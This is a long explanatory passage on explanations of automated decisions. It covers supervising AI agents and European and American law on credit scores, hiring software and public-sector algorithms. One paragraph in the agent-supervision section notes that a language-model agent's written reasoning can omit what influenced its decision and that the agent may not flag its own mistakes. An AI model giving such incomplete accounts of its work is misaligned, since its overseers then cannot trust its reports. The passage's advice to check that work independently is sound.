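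Higher stakes justify more reading. If a misunderstanding could cause a collision, spending five seconds on an explanation is worthwhile, provided that the vehicle can safely wait that long. The National Academies report mentions a 2019 study by Kunze and colleagues in which information about a system's uncertainty helped people take over control from it, but also increased their workload. Several other studies in the report found that more transparent displays didn't make people feel more burdened. A display can therefore be informative without overloading anyone, though an explanation may still take time to read even when people don't feel burdened by it.

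People also choose whether to look at an explanation, as they did in the maze experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which participants could check an AI's answer about a passage by doing the reading task themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. The two methods took about the same effort, and participants tended to accept the answer without checking it. When people work with a robot, using an explanation also has to take less effort than briefly watching the robot.

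### Before, during or after the task

The National Academies report describes a disagreement about when operators should receive explanations. Some researchers argue that real-time displays are more important when systems keep learning, because what operators learned in training goes out of date. Others think that people in demanding military operations will be too busy to review a system's behaviour, so they need explanations in briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards.

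The right time to give an explanation depends on what it is about. Information about what the system is doing now is useful only during the task, while a stable rule is better learned beforehand, when nothing urgent needs attention. In the house-building game, the tree that inferred the player's activity never changed, so the player could have studied it before starting. The tree that chose the robot's actions changed across five phases of the game. The player would have had to learn five versions and remember which one applied, so a short reminder at each change might have worked better than a permanent display.

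An explanation given after a task can be long, but it comes too late to prevent a mistake in that task. It is useful if the person will work with the same system again and the system still behaves the same way. In DARPA's autonomy task, the operator did work with the system again, and used the post-task review to decide what to delegate next. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents a review tool that explains an AI teammate's behaviour after a short mission in Minecraft. If the system has learned from the mission and changed, the review also needs to show what will be different next time.

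### Supervising software agents

Someone supervising a software agent can often pause it while she reads, so time pressure is less of a problem than with a vehicle. The amount of text can be a bigger problem, since an agent that works for hours may produce more than she could read in a day. The National Academies report warns against explanations that recount a system's whole thought process, which one group of researchers called *soliloquies*. These explanations tend to contain more than the person wants to know, and may describe reasoning she can't follow.

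The agent could give the loan officer the information she needs in smaller pieces. Before it starts, it should tell her that it approves anyone who meets two conditions and doesn't check the third. While it works, she needs to see which application it is on and be able to stop it before it sends a refusal. Afterwards, she could review the cases where documents were missing or contradicted each other, which would take less time than reading about every routine approval. She would also need to check a few routine approvals at random, because the agent might not flag its own mistakes as unusual.

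Ordinary software can record which documents the agent opened and which letters it sent, so the officer doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. The agent's reasons are harder to establish if it runs on a language model, because the model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its decision. The house-building experiments avoided this problem because the robot followed the same decision trees that players saw. If the officer's agent writes its own explanations, she may learn more from checking five finished applications against the original documents than from reading the agent's explanations for fifty.

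## What European law requires a decision maker to explain

Unlike a loan officer, who can check a software agent's work against the original documents, a refused applicant usually has only what the lender tells her. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a minimum for what the lender must tell her. It has applied since May 2018, but lawyers disagreed for years about whether it entitled anyone to an explanation. Courts have since settled much of the disagreement, mostly in disputes over credit scores.

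### Two articles and a recital

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on her consent must at least let her ask for a human to step in, give her point of view and contest the decision.

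Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them and, under Article 15(1)(h), whether it makes automated decisions of this kind. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for them. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked.

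Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, lists the right to "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards for automated decisions, but Articles 15 and 22 don't use the word "explanation". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". If an officer at the lender really weighs every application, the applicant will have trouble using either article to find out what the software advised. The right is therefore weakest when a person makes the final decision, which is the arrangement that most experiments on explained advice have tested.

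### The dispute over a right to an explanation

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it decided one case as it did. Article 22 lists the safeguards a decision maker must provide, and an explanation isn't among them. The European Parliament had wanted to include one, but the final text mentions it only in a recital. They took this as a sign that the omission was deliberate. They also pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision exists, so the information these articles require can only describe the system in general. Because Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, they concluded that it also requires only a general description.

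Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who gets it, which they judged by whether it lets her use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system differs much from explaining a decision. Many models always give the same output for the same input, so someone who understands the model and knows her own data can work out why it made its decision.

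The loan rule supports Selbst and Powles's position. If the applicant knows that the lender requires her to meet two of three conditions, and that her file shows a default and a short time in her job, she knows why she was refused. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's distinction matters more for a neural network with hundreds of inputs. A general statement that the lender considers payment history doesn't tell her why it refused her, and a complete description of the network wouldn't help her either.

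### When a score is itself the decision

Courts had to establish who the decision maker was before they could decide what it has to explain. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, is a private company that sells scores to banks, which then decide whether to lend. In case C-634/21, a lender refused someone a loan after getting negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

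In December 2023 the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be a decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score is a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the bureau could say that it had made no decision.

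The CJEU did not set a percentage for how often a bank must follow a score before the score itself counts as a decision. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case, so this case was fairly easy. It would be harder if a bank's officers approved a third of the applicants with low scores, and an applicant can't tell from outside how often her bank follows the score.

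### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The 2023 judgment did not settle how much the applicant is entitled to know. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerns a mobile phone company that refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and showed her a score that contradicted the refusal by indicating very good credit.

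An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given a woman meaningful information about her score. The City of Vienna was supposed to enforce the decision but declined, because it thought the company had already told her enough. She sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company should tell her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The company was also to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much, and whether information is meaningful only if the person can verify it.

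The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result in the person's case. It reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. This reasoning is close to the test Selbst and Powles had proposed. It also largely defeats the argument that Article 15 requires only a general description of the system.

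The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and it must be concise, easy to understand and easy to access. She must be able to tell which of her data the system used. A complex formula isn't enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data about her would have led to a different result. That is nearly a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed such explanations with Russell in the same year as the paper denying that a right to explanation exists.

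A decision maker must explain a decision even when the model behind it is complex. For some models, finding a short reason that is guaranteed to be true, even for one refusal, can take too much computation to be practical. A lender that picks such a model now risks being unable to give the explanation the law requires. This adds a legal reason to Rudin's case for interpretable models.

The CJEU gave people less help with verification. It noted that they can already use Article 15 to see the data an organisation holds about them, including the credit profile the company produced, and check that the data are correct. Our applicant could therefore find somebody else's default in her file without any explanation of the logic. The CJEU also said that if the Vienna court confirmed that Dun & Bradstreet had given its customer a good result and the phone company a bad one, Dun & Bradstreet would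 have to explain the difference. But the judgment does not give people a general right to the material they would need to test an explanation against the system. The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, but the person reading an explanation usually can't tell whether it is faithful.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that telling her more would expose a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula could easily meet this definition. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

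The CJEU ruled that the GDPR precludes a rule like this, because somebody has to weigh the interests on both sides in each case. A decision maker that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must hand the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides whether the person sees all of it or only part.

This procedure also offers the best chance of catching an unfaithful explanation. A judge with the formula, the data and an expert can recalculate the score and compare it with what the company told the customer. But the judgment gives little guidance on how to weigh the competing interests, so two courts could disclose different amounts of the same formula.

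Litigation is also slow. The woman in Vienna won her first case in 2019, and the CJEU answered the questions from her second case more than five years later. The contract in dispute was worth €120 a year, and few people would persist that long over that amount. Those who do are unlikely to be typical of refused customers.

### The German SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, decided four cases against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with the data it stored, the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults or length of credit history. The parties disagreed about how much each type of data affected the scores. The higher regional court in Dresden had ruled largely for the claimants in 2025.

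SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the court's reasoning is better for consumers than the result. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) draws on the written judgments. If a bank or shop based its decision about a customer mainly on a score, SCHUFA must tell the customer what rating it gave each type of data and how much each rating counted. It can't avoid this duty by calling its method a business secret. The Dresden court must now examine each score separately, and the claimants must make two parts of their requests more precise.

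The court also questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. That seems consistent with the CJEU's test, since banks don't receive the base score and so can't draw on it. But the base score is the one consumers are most likely to know, so SCHUFA may not have to explain the score they want explained.

Claimants struggled most to prove that a score had caused their refusal, because they couldn't see how the bank had reached its decision. German courts had disagreed about how much a claimant had to show. In April 2025 LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it, and awarded a claimant €3,000 in damages. Two months later a higher court was stricter, holding in OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that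 the mere possibility that a score influenced somebody isn't enough.

According to Rijo, the Federal Court of Justice named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers. Under its solution, if SCHUFA transmits a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, a court presumes that the score caused the refusal. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares this to lightning and thunder. The applicant doesn't need the bank's internal records. This presumption may be the most useful part of the judgments, because without it most people couldn't show that they had a right to an explanation.

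Hubrig is much less happy with the rest. Under the judgments, people can find out how SCHUFA weighs their data only after a score has harmed them. She thinks this reduces a right to control one's own data to a way of limiting damage.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took a similar view in June in the case of a man who had asked a credit bureau for an explanation in 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and it could use such scores to automatically refuse customers payment by invoice or in instalments. The lower court thought that was enough, but the higher court overturned its ruling because nobody had established whether the company ever made a decision about him.

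Hubrig's objection is strongest for someone planning ahead. A person who intends to apply for a mortgage next year can't use Article 15(1)(h) to learn what is lowering her score. A refusal would entitle her to know, but too late to help that application. She is better protected against wrong data, because she can ask at any time to see what the bureau stores about her.

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, may close part of this gap. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the consumer federation vzbv, calls it the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring. Blasek's (2025) conference slides on an earlier draft list what bureaus would have to disclose, including the weight of the criteria that influence a score most, how informative the score is to a lender, and who received it.

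SCHUFA has meanwhile replaced its scoring model. By Blasek's account, its older scores used more than 250 criteria, many of them hard to explain. The new score, which SCHUFA began introducing in the spring of 2026, uses twelve. SCHUFA says that its transparency drive began in 2022, before the CJEU ruled against it, so the ruling may not have prompted the change. Hubrig doubts that the twelve criteria are as transparent as SCHUFA's publicity suggests, but an exact explanation is much easier to give for twelve criteria than for 250.

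### A fine for deciding without people

Regulators can act for many people at once, which avoids some of the trouble the woman in Vienna had. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities work together, published a summary of the largest such case here, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In that case, 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, and the Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

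Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, the deactivation could become permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The authority found that these were unlawful automated decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has ended the practices and appealed, and there is no final judgment.

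The authority imposed a single fine for both violations, so the amount doesn't show how seriously it took the missing information. Better information would have fixed only the second violation. Even a driver who knew exactly why the software had blocked him would still have lost his income to a decision that, in the authority's view, should not have been made by a computer alone.

### Newer rights when a person makes the decision

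Two newer laws also apply to decisions in which a person takes part. The Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, covers loans. The AI Act covers a wider range of uses that it classifies as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring.

| Provision | Decisions it covers | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Those a computer makes alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | The decision maker, including a bureau whose score others draw strongly on | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
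| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The organisation that uses the system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

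Under the directive, the duty to explain applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal. Consumers can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A directive works through national laws, and iff (2026), a Hamburg research institute for financial services, notes that Germany passed its law well behind schedule, though it took effect on 20 November. The same reform extends the rules to loans under €200, so many small purchases on credit now come with a right to an explanation.

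*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes Article 86 as the last of three layers of explanation in the AI Act. The maker of a high-risk system must first document its design and logic, then give the organisation that uses it instructions on interpreting the output and on human oversight. Only Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give them that right, so it will probably add little for borrowers. It could matter more to a job applicant whom a manager rejected on a system's advice, because the directive doesn't cover her and the GDPR may not either.

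It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set the date at 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on that definition. If only the high-risk chapter were postponed, the right in Article 86 would formally be in force, but an organisation could argue that it doesn't apply to any system yet.

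The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR at the same time. Its new wording for Article 22 would let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automated refusals easier to justify without changing what the lender has to explain. Another change would let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. This could be a bigger obstacle to contesting decisions if organisations used it against applicants who ask for their data to prepare a lawsuit.

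### Which explanations fit the wording

No court has yet gone through the usual kinds of explanation and said which are sufficient, but the CJEU's wording allows some reasonable guesses. Suppose our applicant's lender decides automatically using its three-condition rule, and she asks why it refused her.

| What the lender tells her | Does it fit the wording? |
|---|---|
| The program's source code | No. It is neither concise nor intelligible to her |
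| "We considered your income, payment history and employment" | Probably not. It names the data but no principle |
| "Income +1/6, default −1/3, short job −1/3" | Doubtful. It shows what counted, but not what would have changed the result |
| "With no past default you would have got the loan" | Partly. It is the kind of statement the CJEU suggested, but it doesn't mention her income or job |
| "Your default and short job were enough for a refusal at any income" | Mostly. It gives the reason for her refusal, but not what would have got her the loan |
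| "We require two of three conditions, and you meet only the one on income" | Yes, if it also says what the three conditions are and what data the lender has for each |

The last answer is the best and the quickest to check, but the lender can give it only because its model is so simple. With a complex model, several counterfactuals together would probably come closest. The CJEU spoke of the *extent* to which different data would have changed the result, which suggests more than one example.

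Sovrano and colleagues tried to rate explanation methods more systematically for the AI Act. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability. Exact SHAP values scored 5 for including only inputs that influence the output and 5 for including all of them, while LIME scored 2 on each. DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, scored 5 for including only inputs that influence the output but very low for stability, so similar applicants may get quite different explanations.

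These marks are opinions informed by the literature. ChatGPT produced the first drafts, and the researchers revised every score. They warn that a high total doesn't prove compliance. SHAP's top marks are hard to reconcile with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, under which a SHAP score of zero doesn't establish that a model ignores an input. A lender that chose SHAP because of this ranking could still mislead customers about what would have changed the decision.

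Credit bureaus face a further difficulty that better methods can't remove. Suppose a bureau gives an applicant a score of 88, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 92. A default lowered her score by 6 points, and her short time in her job lowered it by 3. Without the default she would have scored 94 and got the loan, but with a longer time in her job she would have scored 91 and still been refused. The bureau knows how much each factor lowered the score, but only the bank knows the threshold. The bureau can therefore explain the score, as the German judgments require, but can't say what would have changed the result. The bank now has to explain the assessment under the Consumer Credit Directive, but may not know how the bureau calculated the score. She needs both explanations to learn that she would have got the loan without the default.

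## American credit notices and lawsuits over unexplained decisions

The United States has no general right to an explanation like the one in the GDPR, but lenders there must give refused applicants specific reasons. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, applicants should be told a specific reason, such as "their recent change of employment", and not merely that they fell short of the lender's standards.

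The duty applies whether a computer or a person makes the decision. If an officer refused the loan on her own judgement, the stated reasons must be the ones she actually considered. American borrowers therefore never faced the gap that the GDPR leaves when a person takes part in the decision. But ECOA covers only credit, so a rejected job applicant or a prisoner with a high risk score has to rely on other laws, most of which don't require reasons.

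### How a score becomes a reason

Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must send an *adverse-action notice* that gives the principal reasons or tells her she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes how a lender can pick the reasons.

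Under the three-condition loan rule, the lender has little choice about which reasons to give. The applicant failed two conditions, so the notice would list her past default and her time in the job. A second lender might instead add up points and approve anyone with at least 60.

| Factor | Most points possible | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
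| Income | 45 | 25 | 22 | 35 |
| Payment history | 40 | 10 | 27 | 30 |
| Time in job | 15 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 61 | 77 |

The commentary accepts two methods. In the first, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the passing score, and reports the factors where she falls furthest below it. She is 17 points short on payment history and 7 short on time in job, while her income is slightly above that average. In the second, the lender compares her points with the average for all applicants. She is 20 points short on payment history, 10 on income and 7 on time in job.

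If this lender gives two reasons, the first method produces "payment history, time in job" and the second "payment history, income". Both notices comply, although they describe the same refusal by the same model. Full marks for time in job would bring the applicant to only 50 points, while full marks for income would bring her to exactly 60, enough to get the loan. The first method therefore lists a factor that couldn't have changed the decision alone and omits one that could. Neither method is at fault, since the lender is only ranking shortfalls, but a reader could easily take the list as advice.

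The notice can also be very short, in effect a feature attribution without the numbers. The lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

The rules on accuracy are much stricter. The lender must give reasons that describe factors it actually scored, and it can't omit any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If her past default triggered an automatic refusal, the notice must name the default. American law required faithful explanations of credit decisions long before the European court read a similar requirement into the GDPR, though the American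 rules require less detail.

### Models that don't add up points

A neural network doesn't give an applicant 10 points for payment history, so neither of the commentary's two methods applies directly. A lender can use a measure such as a SHAP score in place of each factor's points. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar, but it doesn't explain how to test similarity for a model without points. Attribution methods often identify different inputs as most important, so the choice of method can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

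In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender has to give specific reasons however complicated its algorithm is, and can't use the complexity as a defence. It also said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, 2023-03, it told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if it wasn't the real one.

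The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026.

Withdrawing the circulars didn't amend the statute or the regulation that created the duty. A lender that can't find out which factors led to a refusal still can't describe them accurately. But the CFPB no longer publicly supports its earlier interpretation of that duty for complex models, and lenders may reasonably conclude that the agency is less likely to enforce it.

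### Disputing the data behind a refusal

A notice that gives only "payment history" as the reason is enough to alert an applicant who has always paid her debts to an error. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 gives her a way to find and correct it. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must tell her so and name the bureau that supplied it. She can get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days, and she may find a default that belongs to someone else with the same name.

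She disputes the entry with the bureau, which usually has 30 days to investigate. The bureau passes the dispute to the company that reported the default, and that company must investigate too. If the entry is wrong or nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. She can then apply again, but the Act doesn't require the first lender to reconsider, so its decision may stand even after the data is corrected.

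If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent credit inquiries are one of them. These factors don't count as the reasons for the refusal, because a bureau's score and a lender's decision can depend on different things. An American lender therefore has to explain both, which partly solves the problem that the bureau doesn't know the bank's threshold and the bank doesn't know the bureau's formula.

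The right to dispute data depends on how seriously companies investigate disputes. In *Panchenko v. Comenity Capital Bank*, a man sued after unsuccessfully disputing a debt that a thief had run up in his name. In August 2025 a federal court in California let his FCRA claim against the bank continue but dismissed his claims under three other laws, according to Orrick's *District court rules FDCPA claims survive in fraud case against bank* (2025). In a second case, a woman's credit report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited back the late fees and interest. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) reports that a court in Illinois refused to dismiss her claims against three credit bureaus.

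Neither ruling was a final victory, but both plaintiffs got this far without an explanation of how a score works, because an incorrect entry is wrong whichever model uses it. The CFPB has also withdrawn its guidance in this area, including a circular on what counts as a reasonable investigation and an opinion on matching records by name alone, the practice most likely to put a namesake's default in our applicant's file.

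### Secret algorithms and due process

People can also challenge a public body's decision under the Constitution, which forbids a state to take away a person's liberty or property without *due process of law*. This usually means that the person must learn the grounds for the decision and have a fair chance to answer them. The requirement doesn't apply to private lenders. Three court cases tested whether a public body can meet the requirement when it uses a system whose workings it can't or won't disclose.

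Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't learn how the software weighed the factors. He argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

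The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the inputs, because they came from public records and his own answers to questions, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court barred judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required that judges receive written warnings with each score, including that the method is secret and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. One justice wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

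The court treated a score as accurate if its inputs were accurate. That would protect Loomis if his file included somebody else's conviction, but not if the software had a badly chosen weight or a programming error. The warnings are also an odd substitute for information, because a judge learns from them that the score may be unreliable but not how to tell whether it is unreliable for this defendant.

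A year later, a federal court in Texas took the opposite view of the same problem. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has raised pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept the algorithm secret even from the district, which didn't check the scores. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and their expert couldn't reproduce the scores from the information available.

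In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. A mistake could come from data entry or from the code, and the district wouldn't readily correct it, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's. He let the due-process claim go to trial, but rejected the argument that the scores were too irrational for the district to use. He also saw no need to force SAS to reveal its secret method, since a court could instead stop the district from basing dismissals on it. In a settlement before trial, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify, and paid $237,000 in legal fees.

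The third case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began when Idaho's Medicaid programme cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. The programme calculated each budget with a formula in a spreadsheet. According to Richard Eppink, the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who represented the adults, some budgets fell by 20 or 30 percent, and the state at first called the formula a trade secret.

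The court ordered the state to disclose the budget tool, and the plaintiffs' experts could then examine how the state had built it. Eppink says that officials had thrown out about two-thirds of their records because they contained errors or figures that made no sense, and that the state's own tests had shown differences between regions that nobody could explain. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts while the case continued, because the notices hadn't adequately explained why people's budgets were falling. In 2016 the trial court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of care, violating due process. The state agreed in a settlement to replace it.

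### What the winning arguments were

Of these three cases, Houston comes closest to a victory for explanation, but a counterfactual or a list of important factors wouldn't have met the judge's objection, because the teachers needed enough information to recalculate their scores. A teacher who learned that her pupils' maths results had lowered her score still wouldn't know whether the software had handled those results correctly.

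In Idaho, the lack of an explanation was enough for the court to block the cuts temporarily, but the court struck down the tool itself because of bad data and poor testing. The plaintiffs could prove those faults only because they had the formula and the records behind it, and experts to examine them. The affected people would have learned much less from a clear letter about their own budgets.

Other challenges succeed on grounds that have little to do with the model. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could get, and many lost hours after it replaced nurses' judgement. A state judge struck down the rule in 2018 because the agency hadn't given the public proper notice of the change, which would have been grounds to strike it down even if the algorithm had been accurate and easy to understand.

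Cases like these show which arguments a court will accept and at what stage, but not how often challenges succeed. The Houston teachers had a union and the Idaho plaintiffs had experienced civil-rights lawyers, but people who accept a smaller budget, or never learn that software set it, don't appear in court reports. Loomis lost under the same constitutional principle that helped the others, so a win in one court is weak evidence of how another will rule. The digital-rights group EFF argues in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) that any system a government uses for consequential decisions should be interpretable, explainable and auditable. Of these requirements, the three cases most strongly support the one that systems be auditable.

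### Hiring software as a credit bureau

People who lose a job opportunity because of a private company's software can't invoke due process, so some have turned to the FCRA. The act covers companies that compile reports on people for employers as well as for lenders, and their duties include letting applicants see and dispute what a report contains.

In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court. Eightfold's software helps employers such as Microsoft and PayPal assess candidates. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* treats these assessments as consumer reports under the Act and alleges that the company collected data about the plaintiffs without the required disclosures or consent. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly gave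 applicants labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person had read their applications. Fortune (2026) likens the claim to the rule that requires credit bureaus to explain a low score.

Eightfold asked a federal court in April 2026 to dismiss the case. It argues that it only makes software that employers use internally and isn't a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The outcome may depend largely on whether Eightfold adds information from elsewhere or only analyses what applicants and employers supply. Built In notes that the plaintiffs can cite the CFPB's 2024 view that the Act covers algorithmic hiring scores. But the CFPB withdrew Circular 2024-06, which stated that view, eight months before they sued, so the court has no current guidance from the agency to follow.

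Even if the job seekers win, they might not learn why an employer rejected them. The Act gives people a right to see their files, but with an exception for risk scores and similar predictors. The right would help most if a file listed the wrong degree or a job the person never held, and less with a label such as "introvert", which is harder to prove wrong.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a better-known suit over hiring software, is about discrimination. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 the judge let claims under California's employment law proceed. The plaintiffs don't have to show that anyone owed them an explanation. If they prove that the software unlawfully disadvantages a group, it won't matter how clearly Workday can explain the software.

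### New state rules from January 2027

Colorado and California have written broader rules on automated decisions, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's rules replace a 2024 AI law that never came into force. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law on 27 April 2026. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay the replacement, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date in both states.

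| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those that a system's output materially influences, even if a person decides | Those that a business makes without real human involvement |
| What a person can learn | The decision, the system's role and her rights, within 30 days of an adverse outcome; more about the system and data on request | On request, the system's purpose, how it processed her information, its output and how the business used it |
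| Wrong data | She can have factual errors corrected, but not scores, predictions or opinions | The rules for automated decisions add no right to correction, though the state's privacy law has a general one |
| Human review | Where commercially reasonable | A way to opt out, or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions |

California's rules are meant to give people more insight into how a system reached its output, but a business can avoid them by having a qualified person review each case. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is harder to avoid this way. It also requires a human reviewer to examine the underlying evidence, know the main factors behind the output, have the authority to change the decision, and not simply default to the output. But a company can withhold trade secrets if it tells the affected person that it is doing so. Only the attorney general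 can enforce the law, so a Colorado resident can't use it to bring a lawsuit like the Houston teachers'.

The Colorado statute doesn't require a company to give the principal reasons for a decision. The state's attorney general proposed adding this requirement in August 2026, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). As Byte Back (2026) describes the draft, a vague reference to internal policies wouldn't be enough, and lenders already meet this standard under ECOA. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that an employer would break the rules if it couldn't state the principal reasons for an adverse result, so it couldn't use a vendor's tool that doesn't supply them.

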